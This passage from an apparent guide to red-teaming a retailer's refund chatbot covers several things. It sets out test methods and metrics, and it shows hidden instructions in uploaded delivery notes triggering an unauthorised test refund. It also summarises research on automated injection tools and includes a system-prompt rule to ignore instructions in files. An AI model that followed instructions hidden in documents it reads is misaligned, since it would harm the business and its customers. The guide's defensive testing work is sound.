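| Main concerns | Scams that pass as genuine, attacks that stop the service, and harmful content | Replies that offend Malaysian religious, cultural or racial sensitivities | Harmful replies in six categories, including misinformation and hate |
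| Existing or seed prompts | 300 and 100 from two public sets, plus 50 of the testers' own | 68 questions from the company | None reported |
| New attacks | 386 prompts written by people, then 380 written by a model | 680 prompts, from applying ten attack methods to each seed | About 27,000 prompts from a tool that adapted to the replies |
| Reported work | 137 hours by the testers | 11 days over about three weeks | About 50 hours each for the airport and the testers, plus a week for the developer |
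| Published result | "Resilient to a variety of adversarial attack vectors", with no rates | Safer than the bare model, with the figures disguised | No success rates |

Advai began with the existing prompts to get a quick impression of CheckMate. People then wrote attacks to find ways the service could fail. Finally, a language model produced variations on the human attacks, to estimate how often those failures would occur. With repeats, the 380 model-written prompts became 1,112 queries. The human part of the evaluation took 115 of the 137 hours, while building the semi-automated system took only 16.

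The public sets were a weak guide to CheckMate's overall robustness. Advai says this is because a general benchmark doesn't reflect a service with a narrow job and its own system prompt and review steps. IMDA similarly recommends adapting attack techniques and goals from both sets rather than using the sets as ready-made tests of an application.

AI Verify Foundation's account attributes CheckMate's good result to its design. The service reviews inputs and outputs separately, restricts what users can send and receive, and answers one message at a time. That explanation is plausible, but the account describes no test of CheckMate without those restrictions, so the model may also have contributed. Either way, the result doesn't transfer to the retailer's assistant, because customers can argue with it over many messages.

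In the Fourtitude case, the company supplied questions about subjects that could cause offence in Malaysia, which the testing firm might not have known about. This saved preparation time and made the tests more relevant. But the 680 prompts still covered only the original 34 topics. Rewriting a question ten ways tests whether the wording matters, but it doesn't test for harms missing from the original list.

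AIDX, the testing firm, also ran the same tests on the chatbot and on its underlying model. A small team can do this inexpensively. If the retailer's assistant fails as often as the bare model, its filters add little protection against those attacks. In AIDX's published chart, the complete chatbot did better than the bare model, but the figures are disguised, so the chart doesn't show by how much.

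Changi's test came closest to how a persistent attacker behaves. PRISM Eval's tool wrote a prompt, scored the reply and used the score to write the next prompt. It measured the average number of steps needed to get an unwanted answer. But there is no agreed standard for how many steps make a public chatbot robust enough, so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations.

The tool's makers had designed that version largely for testing language models, and the case study recommends adding techniques suited to complete chatbots. Guardrails AI filled some of this gap by simulating ordinary travellers in about 100 conversations on each topic and checking for made-up facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. PRISM Eval's tool is now open source, according to IMDA, so the retailer could try it. The retailer would have to replace the tool's general definition of a harmful reply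 with specific outcomes of its own, such as an unauthorised refund in the payment log.

For a small team, CheckMate's order of work is the best of the three. People find the failures first, then use automation to measure how often they occur and check whether other wordings also cause them. Google recommends building a test set in much the same way, by writing a few dozen examples in each category by hand and expanding them with software. It advises making the handwritten examples resemble real use and avoiding obviously toxic language, which filters will probably catch. The questions should also vary in length, vocabulary and form, because 200 near-copies of one complaint test little more than a single copy does.

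### Testing what the assistant reads

The chat box is the easiest route to test, so teams can end up spending the whole week on it. The retailer's assistant also reads uploaded files, order records and policy pages, and each needs its own tests.

A safe test has four stages:

1. The developer prepares two copies of an ordinary delivery note and hides the harmless nonsense-word instruction in one of them.
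2. A tester uploads each copy and asks the same ordinary question about the order. If the nonsense word appears only with the altered note, the assistant has followed the instruction.
3. The developer checks what text the assistant received from the file.
4. If the harmless instruction worked, the team tests whether the same route can trigger a refund in the payment system's test mode.

The third stage prevents a false sense of security when an attack fails. The program that extracts text from PDFs might have dropped the hidden instruction before it reached the model, in which case the attack might succeed after an upgrade. Four of the 17 projects in the Singapore trial reported lacking this detailed view inside the application.

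Software can also process different kinds of file in different ways. Advai tested text, images and images with captions separately, because CheckMate's model processes text and pictures through separate components. The retailer should try an ordinary PDF, a scanned one and a photograph of a delivery note, if the upload function accepts them.

Delivery instructions saved with an old order are worth testing separately, because a customer could write something there today that the assistant reads next month, when the customer asks an innocent-looking question. The developer can imitate this by saving a harmless instruction with an invented order and starting a new chat. For policy pages, the team may only need to check who can edit them. If only two trusted employees can, one quick test is enough, but if customers' reviews appear on the same pages, testing them becomes a higher priority.

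### Recording attempts so that others can repeat them

A finding that nobody can reproduce is hard to fix. Suppose the refund specialist gets the assistant to grant an undeserved refund on Tuesday and saves a screenshot. On Friday the developer sends the same message and the assistant refuses. The supplier may have updated the model, a colleague may have edited the policy page, the order may already show a refund, or the difference may be due to chance. The developer can't tell which from the screenshot.

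Advai gave every CheckMate test an identifier that recorded the type of input, the attacker's objective, the experiment, the run, the particular input and the repeat. At the retailer, "PDF-refund-3-12-5-2" would mean a PDF aimed at getting a refund, in the third experiment of that kind and the twelfth run, using file number 5 for the second time. An identifier takes seconds to write, and it lets the team group all its attempts to get refunds or find every test that used a particular file.

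Each identifier should lead to a record of:

- the complete conversation, including the assistant's refusals, and any files;
- the model version, its settings, the system prompt and the policy pages;
- the customer account and the state of the order before the test;
- the tool calls, payments and records opened;
- the time, the tester and the result.

The team should also record failed attempts, because otherwise it can't tell whether an attack worked once in two tries or once in 200. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the success rate from one session may not recur in another, so they recommend repeating the run to get an approximate figure.

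The testing tools can also change. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the Changi tests, which made the earlier scripts incompatible. The team had to adjust them before it could finish. The retailer should note the version of its scanner and avoid updating it midweek. A company that hires outsiders should also agree with them on who keeps the records. In the Fourtitude case, AIDX planned to delete all test data and results at the end of the project. Deletion protects confidential information, but the company can't rerun the attacks after a repair unless it has its own copy.

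### Deciding when to stop

The team needs limits on time, attempts and damage before it starts. The limit on damage takes priority, so testers stop immediately if they see a real customer's details, move real money or find that the copy they are testing has reached a system outside the test.

In all other cases, the first success on the copy is a reason to keep testing. Suppose the specialist obtains two £40 refunds on an £80 order. If the team stops there, the developer may just tell the model to watch for two claims on one order. Further tests could show that the same trick works across two orders, on different days, or through two accounts that share a payment card. The repair would then need to track total refunds by customer or card, not just by order. Making five more attempts that afternoon is much less work than dealing with the wider problem after launch.

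Deciding when to stop after repeated failure is harder. The manufacturer's test used about 40 test cases for each threat in each language, a reasonable target where the retailer can automate the testing. For manual work, a time limit is more practical. The team might allow half a day for a case near the top of the list and an hour for one near the bottom, then move on if the attempts are still failing.

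No small team can rule out very rare failures by testing. If attempts are independent, catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. In a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, and IMDA's guide repeats that figure, but 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure. Either number is too many for people to type by hand. For something as serious as access to other customers' orders, the retailer should enforce the rule in ordinary code instead of trying to prove by sampling that the model never breaks it.

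### An illustrative week for two people

The following five-day plan for the invented retailer is an illustration that combines steps from the published guides and cases. It assumes that the copy, the permissions and the API connection are ready on Monday morning, because building the connection alone took about a week at Changi.

| Day | Refund specialist | Developer | Published practice behind it |
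|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Makes honest claims, then tries the chat-based abuse cases once each | Checks that the copy records every tool call and payment, and that the database restores correctly | IMDA's advice to start with a small sample |
| Tuesday | Tells false stories and makes split claims, changing the approach after each refusal | Tries to open one customer's order from another's account, then starts a slow overnight scan | Expert manual testing at CheckMate, and paced traffic after the manufacturer's shutdown |
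| Wednesday | Writes 40 realistic seed messages from the week's findings | Tests PDFs, photographs and saved delivery instructions | Separate tests for each input type at CheckMate, and Google's handwritten seeds |
| Thursday | Removes unrealistic variations, then follows up anything odd from earlier in the week | Expands the seeds to 200 messages and runs each five times overnight | Expansion of seeds at Fourtitude, and open-ended testing from IMDA |
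| Friday | Checks a sample of the automated results, then writes up what each success would cost the business | Repeats each success from a clean database and completes the records | Human review and traceable repeats at CheckMate |

Thursday night's run of 1,000 conversations would take about five and a half hours, at 20 seconds each, one after another. The team would check the payment log to see which conversations led to a refund, and could save the successful attacks as regression tests. The specialist wouldn't have time on Friday to assess every reply that needs interpretation, so they would read only a sample.

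The plan gives little time to the test in which an uploaded file attacks the program that handles uploads. The two testers may lack the skills for it, and a badly run test could damage the copy. The developer can check that the program is up to date and isolated from other systems, then pass the test to a penetration tester.

If the team runs short of time during the week, it should drop the broad scan before the refund tests or the files. The supplier has probably already tried many of the scanner's general attacks on the model, but nobody outside the retailer has tested whether a customer can claim two refunds for the same kettle.

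## Judging the results

By Friday, the retailer's two testers have their notes from the manual tests and the records of 1,000 automated conversations. Suppose the payment log shows that 30 of those conversations ended with a refund the retailer should not have paid. That is 3%, but the team can't tell from this figure alone whether to release the assistant. The 30 refunds could have come from one loophole or several, and an assistant can also get a low percentage by turning honest customers away.

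### What to measure

The table defines the main measures and gives invented results for the retailer.

| Measure | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal | 30 of 1,000 conversations, or 3% |
| Task performance without an attack | The share of ordinary requests that the assistant handles correctly | 196 of the 200 functional test questions, or 98% |
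| Task performance under attack | The share of legitimate requests it handles correctly when hostile text is present | 41 of 50 honest questions about a doctored delivery note, or 82% |
| Turns to success | The number of messages an attacker sends before an attack works | Four of ten manual attempts worked within ten messages |
| False refusal rate | The share of legitimate requests that the feature or its filters wrongly block | 3 of 100 genuine damage claims, or 3% |

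As in Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate depends on what the team divides by. The team produced the 1,000 conversations by running each of 200 messages five times. If the 30 refunds came from 12 of those messages, 6% of the messages worked at least once, while 3% of the conversations ended in a refund. The team should report both figures.

An attack can also partly succeed, for instance if the assistant reveals another customer's town but not the street. For such cases, IMDA describes the attack success value, a graded measure of how closely the output matches the attacker's goal. But it also advises keeping scores simple, because people apply complicated scales inconsistently. The retailer's team has already decided that any detail of another customer's order counts as a success, so it can use a yes-or-no score.

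A model's task performance under attack can differ sharply from its performance without one. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the universities of Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, tested a filter called PromptGuard on a small model, Qwen3-4B. One type of hidden instruction hijacked the unprotected model on 46% of 420 tasks, and the filter cut that to 0.2%. When there was no attack, the model completed 64% of tasks with the filter and 62% without it. Under attack, it completed only 16% of users' tasks with the filter, compared with 32% without it. Filters of this kind discard the whole document when they find something suspicious, including the facts the user needed. A team that measured only attack success and performance without attacks would have missed this loss and thought the filter nearly perfect.

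Good performance under attack doesn't prove safety either. In another of the study's tests, a larger model completed 92.5% of users' tasks while attackers hijacked it on 30% of them. An agent can answer the user's question and carry out the attacker's instruction in the same session, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

Turns to success measures how persistent an attacker has to be, but an average can mislead. Suppose four of the refund specialist's ten attempts worked, after 3, 5, 6 and 10 messages, and the specialist gave up on the other six after 20. The average for the successes is six messages, but that leaves out the six failures. "Four in ten attempts worked within ten messages" is a better summary.

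Justified and false refusals also need separate counts. IMDA's refusal rate combines them, so a rise after an update could mean that the assistant now refuses more fraudulent claims or that it refuses more genuine claims for broken kettles. The team can tell which only if it also tests genuine claims.

### Graders and their mistakes

For refunds, the payment log shows whether an attack worked. He and colleagues followed the same principle. They used a language model to score failed attacks and guide the search for better ones, but counted an attack as successful only when the test environment's own check confirmed that the agent had completed the attacker's task. The retailer has no such record for an offensive reply or an absurd promise, so a person or a model has to read the text.

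A rule-based grader searches for set words or patterns. It is cheap and always gives the same result for the same text, but it misses paraphrases and unusual spellings. It can also misclassify polite replies. Goh and colleagues list "I am sorry" among the phrases that keyword searches treat as signs of a refusal, so "I am sorry your kettle arrived cracked, and your refund is on its way" would count as a refusal.

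Ready-made safety classifiers, which are small models trained to spot harmful content, can miss harmless replies that break a product owner's rules. Goh and colleagues imagine a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to stay out of conversations about self-harm. If the chatbot responds to such a conversation with a kind and sensible reply, a classifier will detect nothing harmful and won't flag the broken rule.

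A general language model can apply such a rule if the team writes it into the grading instructions. Goh and colleagues found this the most effective way to detect refusals, because their two chatbots declined requests in different ways. But model graders can mark the same reply differently on different runs, and IMDA warns that they may give longer answers higher marks and share the weaknesses of the model under test. The grader receives the attacker's text, so an instruction aimed at the assistant might influence the grader too.

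The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of grader. In GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, a model sorts replies into "reject", "reframe" and "engage", and the refusal rate includes both outright rejections and safe redirections. The retailer would need its own labels, because an assistant that declines a refund but promises a £40 voucher has redirected the customer and still cost the company £40.

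Human graders understand context best, but they are slow and may disagree about subjective harms. The tester who wrote an attack may be too keen to see it succeed, so the other tester should grade it. When comparing two versions of the assistant, the team should use the same grader for both. In a joint exercise published by NIST, government AI safety institutes found that small differences in method, including how testers score the answers, can have a large effect on results.

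#### Checking the grader

Goh and colleagues advise organisations to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally by comparing its marks with human ones. The specialist and the developer can start by marking the same 30 replies separately and then settling their disagreements, since a grader can't apply a rule that its owners interpret differently.

Suppose a model grader then checks all 1,000 conversations for promises the retailer would never honour, and flags 60. The specialist reads those 60 and confirms 45. The specialist also reads a random 100 of the 940 that the grader passed, and finds two bad promises. If that rate holds across all 940, the grader missed about 19. The true total is then about 64. The grader found about 70% of them, and a quarter of its flags were wrong.

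But the grader's overall failure rate, 6.0%, is close to the corrected rate of 6.4%, because its two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. A team that compared only the totals would trust the grader too much. The estimate of 19 missed promises is also rough, because finding two in a sample of 100 passes is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 2 to 66. The specialist should read more of the passes if the difference would affect the decision to release.

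How often a grader agrees with a human marker is a poor test of the grader when failures are rare. If 3% of conversations contain a failure, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect human marker 97% of the time while catching no failures. The team should record missed failures and false alarms separately. Goh and colleagues also point to the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for judging whether a model can replace human markers. They note that when the model does badly, the fault may lie in the human definitions as well as in the grading instructions.

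### Pass marks and hard gates

IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before testing, so that nobody can move it to suit the results. The team may still change the mark afterwards if it has evidence and records its reasons. For example, it might tighten the mark if the harm is worse than expected, or relax it if another safeguard now limits the damage. Goh and colleagues suggest using the first results as a baseline. A team can follow both recommendations by running a small trial, setting the mark, and only then starting the full test.

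Where no obvious figure exists, IMDA suggests comparing the product with, for example, human staff, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version. The retailer can usefully compare its assistant with its staff, who were paying some false claims long before the assistant was introduced.

A hard gate is a failure that blocks release even if it happens only once, whatever the overall score. IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as terrorist content and mishandled conversations about self-harm. It accepts no benchmark failures in these two areas. IMDA adds that a product that passes has dealt with the known cases but could still fail on an unusual one.

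The retailer's team might have written these marks on Monday morning:

| Outcome | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One customer sees another's details | Hard gate | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| A customer collects more than £50 without human approval | Hard gate | Ordinary code can enforce the limit |
| The assistant refunds goods that arrived safely | No more often than staff do on the same claims | No seller can detect every lie |
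| The assistant writes something offensive or makes an absurd promise | At most 5% of attempts | Embarrassing, but the retailer can recover |
| The assistant or a filter blocks a genuine claim | At most 2% of claims | Honest customers pay for this mistake |

If 28 of the 30 bad refunds took a customer past £50 without approval, the assistant fails regardless of the 3% average. It also fails on genuine claims because it blocked three in 100.

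#### Litmus and the 95% mark

Singapore's government agencies can test their AI products with Litmus, a service that grew out of the pilot by Goh and colleagues. GovTech Singapore's page on the service, *Litmus*, describes it as a proof of concept. According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts on security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. An agency that ran every prompt could therefore pass with 80 unsafe responses.

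IMDA gives sensible reasons for this tolerance. Most of the public mean no harm and won't attempt a sophisticated or persistent attack, so a government chatbot mainly has to resist casual mischief. The prompts include some harder attacks to account for the occasional skilled attacker, but perhaps no application can withstand every ingenious one. Agencies can also change the pass mark, and even one serious failure, such as harmful advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

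But an average is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can choose which of the 80 weak points to use. The failures may also be concentrated in one area. If the four categories had 400 prompts each, a chatbot could give unsafe answers to a fifth of the security prompts, answer every other prompt safely and still score 95%. The score also depends on the mix of prompts. A chatbot with 160 unsafe answers to 1,600 prompts scores 90% and fails, but adding 1,600 easy prompts that it answers safely would raise the score to 95%. IMDA itself warns that a product with 99% accuracy may have critical failures in the remaining 1%.

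A 95% mark is reasonable as a first screen for a chatbot that only answers questions. Goh and colleagues point out that even a poor score needn't rule out release if something outside the model, such as a login requirement, makes attacks less likely. For the retailer's refund tool, 95% would be too low, because a customer who found a method that worked could repeat it until somebody noticed.

### How much a clean run proves

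Suppose the team makes 300 attempts to get another customer's details, chosen at random from some large pool, and none succeeds. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

When *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of runs of *n* tests would produce at least one failure. Statisticians call the 3/*n* approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a caution against reading too much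 into a complication rate of zero.

| Random tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A bound of 1% may sound reassuring, but if 20,000 customers use the assistant each month, it leaves room for 200 failures.

Repeating a message adds less information than testing a new one. On Thursday the team ran 200 messages five times each, for 1,000 conversations. If all of them had been clean, the bound would be 0.3% if every conversation were an independent test, and 1.5% if the repeats added nothing. The right bound is probably somewhere between the two.

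The same formula shows why catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, and not the 10,000 in IMDA's guide. The chance of missing the failure every time, 0.9999^*n*, must fall to 0.0001:

*n* = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100.

If a feature fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 10,000 prompts would produce one failure on average, but many tests of that length would produce none. Reaching the usual 95% confidence of seeing at least one failure would take about 30,000 prompts.

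#### Why the bound doesn't apply to an attacker

All these figures assume that the tests resemble the messages the assistant will receive in use. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, states that the rule of three requires independent trials with the same probability of failure in each. An attacker breaks both conditions by learning from each refusal and choosing a next message that looks more likely to work. If one message in a million would open another customer's order, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it can send it repeatedly.

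In the study by He and colleagues, two standard types of fixed attack never hijacked the model Qwen3.6-27B in 420 tasks each, which gives an upper bound of 0.7% on the success rate of either type. An automated search that revised its attack up to 248 times then hijacked the same model on 28 of 40 tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because He and colleagues chose those 40 tasks because they were vulnerable on another model, and three other fixed attacks had already succeeded on 27% to 33% of the 420 tasks. Still, the bound was correct only for the two types of attack it came from.

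The retailer can use the rule of three for accidents, such as how often an ordinary question brings up the wrong customer's order, if it samples real questions at random. For deliberate abuse, it should just report what the team tried, how long they spent and what happened.

### The cost of a filter

A filter can lower the attack success rate and still make the product worse. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 20 are attacks. If a filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the other messages, it stops 18 attacks and about 100 legitimate messages.

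| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Genuine messages | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

The filter blocks 18 attacks and about 100 genuine customer messages. It is right about 99% of the time, but roughly 85% of the messages it blocks are genuine because honest customers far outnumber attackers.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. If all 18 attacks would have won £40 refunds, the filter saves £720. If each wrongly blocked customer takes £5 of staff time, it costs about £500, not counting sales lost when customers give up and shop elsewhere. But if only one attack in ten would have worked without the filter, the saving falls to £72 and the filter loses money. If an attack could expose the whole customer database, the filter would be worth having even if it wrongly blocked a hundred customers.

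Many filters score each message and block those above a threshold, which the team can often adjust. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more customers. The team can also choose which messages the filter checks. If only 500 of the 10,000 messages ask for a refund and all 20 attacks are among them, checking only those 500 would stop the same 18 attacks and wrongly block about five customers.

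The 90% describes messages, not people, since someone whose message is blocked can reword it and try again.

### Counting weaknesses instead of attacks

A red team can produce many successful attacks by repeating itself. He et al. studied how this affects developers who retrain a model on the attacks that beat it. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Both tools use reinforcement learning: they try many attacks and adjust towards whatever succeeds. PISmith hijacked the model on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33% and collected 4,282.

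He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. Two of the three revised their wording repeatedly, making around 250 attempts per task. The most successful attack on the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection hijacked it on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the most successful attack on the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

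This is probably because the tools became stuck on a few tricks. Once a tool finds one that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it is rewarded for using it again. Researchers call this mode collapse. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, says that when a supplier boasts of testing against thousands of successful attacks, buyers should ask how many were really the same one.

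Training on more attacks did not by itself weaken the defence. He and colleagues built a third tool that earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks, even more than PISmith. The copy trained on them did better than the other two copies given the same kind of training, and attackers hijacked it on 8 of the 40 tasks.

The evidence has clear limits:

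- The gap between 19 and 11 tasks is uncertain. If the two results came from separate random samples, a rough 95% interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 41 percentage points. Because both copies faced the same 40 tasks, a proper comparison would need the results for each task.
- The larger collection trained the weaker defence in three of four set-ups, but the other gaps were small. Attackers hijacked 11 tasks against 10 in one set-up and 8 against 6 in another, and in the fourth the result went the other way, 5 against 6.
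- He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would work in general. The attacking model was also small, and a stronger one might have done more damage.
- A language model judged how much variety each collection contained, and nobody had checked its judgements against human ones. He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety was the only cause.

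The study is therefore suggestive, and it concerns training a model, which the retailer won't be doing. But its warning about duplicates applies to any list of findings. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition in which similar tricks beat quite different products. A fake approval from a senior manager got past an expenses assistant, and much the same trick made a supply assistant place an inflated order.

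Suppose 22 of the retailer's 30 bad refunds came from claiming twice on one order, six from spreading claims over two orders, and two from a false story about a missing parcel. A report of "30 successful attacks" would exaggerate the number of problems.

The team can judge whether both attacks exploit the same weakness by checking whether one repair would stop them. A limit on total refunds per order would stop the 22 but not the six, so they look like separate weaknesses, whereas a limit per customer would stop all 28, so they would count as one weakness. Because the grouping depends partly on the repair, the team should treat it as provisional. It should also keep the original counts, because a trick that worked 22 times is probably easy for customers to find.

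### Rating severity

Before testing, the team scored each abuse case from 1 to 3 for severity by imagining what might happen. It can now rate each weakness using evidence from the tests. Goh and colleagues define severity levels within a single category. For example, a derogatory remark about a group ranks below a call for violence against it, so the two can have different consequences. The retailer can do the same for privacy by ranking the disclosure of an order date below that of a home address, although either would trigger the hard gate.

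| Weakness | Evidence from the week | Severity | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split claims get past the £50 limit | 28 of 1,000 automated conversations | 2 | Blocks it under a hard gate |
| Another customer's order date appears in the chat | Once in 300 attempts | 3 | Blocks it under a hard gate |
| Hidden text in a delivery note controls part of the reply | 4 of 20 uploads | 3, until further tests show what else it can control | Blocks it for now |
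| The assistant writes a rude poem about the retailer | 1 of 40 attempts | 1 | None, since it is within the 5% mark |

The rating should reflect the worst result the weakness could plausibly cause, which may be much worse than what happened in the test. The testers' hidden instruction only made the assistant repeat a nonsense word, but a fraudster could use the same weakness to show a customer a link to a fake payment page, so the team should not rate the finding as harmless.

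Frequency should have its own column. The order date appeared only once, but that proves the look-up tool can open the wrong record. The developer should look for the cause in the code before anyone debates whether one in 300 is rare.

Weaknesses can also be worse in combination. An outside link in a reply and a look-up tool that returns too much data may each be minor faults, but with hidden text in a file they make up the "lethal trifecta" behind EchoLeak. After rating each item, the team should reread the whole list for findings that could combine into a more serious attack.

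## Fixing, retesting and watching after release

In the retailer's week of tests, hidden text in a delivery note made the assistant repeat a nonsense word in 4 of 20 uploads. The following Monday, the developer changes the hidden text to ask for a refund, with the payment system still in test mode. The refund specialist uploads the note and asks when the order arrived. The assistant gives the right date, but the payment log also shows a £32 refund for a kettle that arrived safely.

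### Reproducing the fault and finding the weak part

The developer uploads the altered note 20 times and an unaltered copy 20 times, restoring the order database before each attempt and asking the same question. Suppose the altered note produces six refunds and the unaltered copy produces none. If the hidden text made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all six refunds came from attempts with the altered note, so the text is very probably the cause.

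The developer then traces one of the six through the system. The program that opens PDFs passed on the hidden text. The input filter screened the chat message but never received the file's contents. The system prompt didn't mention instructions in files. The model called the refund tool, and the payment software checked that £32 was below the £50 limit and paid.

If the filter had examined the file, the developer could look up the score it gave. IMDA distinguishes filters that don't detect an attack at all from those that detect it but score it below the blocking threshold. The second kind may only need a lower threshold. IMDA also suggests running the model and system prompt on their own, without retrieved documents or earlier messages, to see whether the failure persists.

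Changing any of these parts might have stopped this refund. The payment software matters most because it controls the money and it treated the model's request as proof that the customer was owed a refund.

### Where a fix can go

| Place | Change at the retailer | What it can guarantee | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tell the model to ignore instructions in files | Nothing, though attacks may succeed less often | The model may ignore useful facts in files too |
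| Filter | Screen each file's text before the model reads it | Nothing, because an attacker can reword the text | It will block some honest customers |
| Model | Switch to one that resists injected instructions better | Nothing, though the improvement may be large | The team has to repeat all its tests |
| Tool permissions | Stop the refund tool from paying if the order has an uploaded file | No file can trigger an automatic payment, if the code is correct | Honest customers who upload files wait longer |
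| Human approval | Have staff decide every refund that involves a file | No such refund goes out without a person's decision | It takes staff time, and an attacker may fool the staff |
| Removing the function | Stop accepting files | Nobody can attack through an upload | Customers lose an easy way to send evidence |

Changing the prompt, filter or model only makes the assistant less likely to follow hidden text. In its interim advice on AI agents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on prompts alone. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that it also warned against relying solely on models' built-in safeguards, since attackers may get around them. The NCSC published the advice on 20 August 2026 and will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for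 Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and some of its strictest measures, such as running an agent on its own hardware, would be excessive for the retailer.

David C is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Marking outside text as data, for example with tags around it, can make injection harder, but he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. These measures are often cheap and worth having, but even with them in place, the retailer shouldn't let the payment software trust the model.

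### Assuming the worst about the model's output

Security testers advise assuming that a model could produce any output once it has read text from someone the company doesn't trust. This is deliberately pessimistic, since the altered note failed in 14 of its 20 uploads, but it directs the team's attention to what the surrounding software does with a bad output. However the attacker words the attack, the payment software can refuse a refund call, the chat window can show a malicious link as plain text, and the look-up tool can reject a request for an order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer.

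David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can request a refund but can't approve one, so a model that has read the customer's file should also only be able to request one. Applied strictly, the rule would end automatic refunds, because customers also write the chat messages. The retailer accepts some fraud through the chat in return for quick service. David C says that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

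The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six agencies from five countries, is more restrictive. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and prioritizing reversibility over efficiency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also points companies to established controls such as least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access its task requires).

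The retailer decides that if an order has an uploaded file, the refund tool will send a request to staff instead of paying, and the payment software enforces this rule. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, hidden text could cause the model to treat a particular refund as not needing approval.

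Staff should check the order record and the file as well as the assistant's summary, because hidden text in the file may have influenced the summary. If customers submit 600 claims with files a month and each claim takes three minutes to check, staff will spend 30 hours a month on checks. If that is too much, the retailer could stop accepting files.

The retailer's software also has to check for uploaded files every time the model calls the refund tool. If it checked only when a chat opened, a customer could upload a file a minute later and still get an automatic refund. The six agencies describe a similar problem with a hypothetical support agent that received broad permissions at start-up and kept relying on them. An attacker who compromised a connected scheduling tool could use the agent's account functions and move on to the agents that handled refunds.

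### Retesting the attack and ordinary use

The developer first tests the payment software without the model by sending it a few refund calls for orders with and without files. The team then repeats the original attack through the chat. If the attack had worked 6 times in 20 and the repair did nothing, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 1,000.

The order date appeared in another customer's chat only once in 300 attempts, so twenty repeats without a leak would be much weaker evidence that the repair worked. A repair that did nothing would pass that test about 94% of the time. The developer therefore has to test the corrected code directly.

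The specialist then tries to get around the repair by uploading the file later in the chat, sending a photograph instead of a PDF, and starting a new chat about an order that already has a file. If the new chat produces a refund, the developer might find that the software linked the upload to the chat instead of the order but kept the file's text in the order record. The developer corrects this and the team tests again. Red-teamers call these alternating rounds of attack and repair a break-fix cycle.

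A fix can also make the assistant worse at ordinary work. Suppose the developer also tells the model, in the system prompt, to disregard everything in uploaded files. The assistant correctly handled 48 of 50 genuine claims with ordinary delivery notes before the change, but now handles 39, because it ignores the order numbers in the notes and asks customers for details they have already sent. The instruction adds little protection against fraud, since the payment software already blocks these refunds. The developer rewrites the instruction to say that the model may use facts from a file but must not follow instructions in it.

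IMDA warns that fixing one kind of failure can cause others, so it recommends rerunning the full test set after any change to the system prompt. The retailer's rerun should include its 200 functional questions and its genuine damage claims, which measure false refusals.

### Turning the finding into a regression test

Zhou proposes a two-stage process for regulated software, such as healthcare and clinical research systems. In the exploration stage, people or automated tools look for ways to make a feature break its rules. In the consolidation stage, the team turns some successful attacks into repeatable tests. The most valuable tests go into a frozen suite, which runs automatically after specified changes. These tests check that the output meets set conditions, so its wording can vary between runs.

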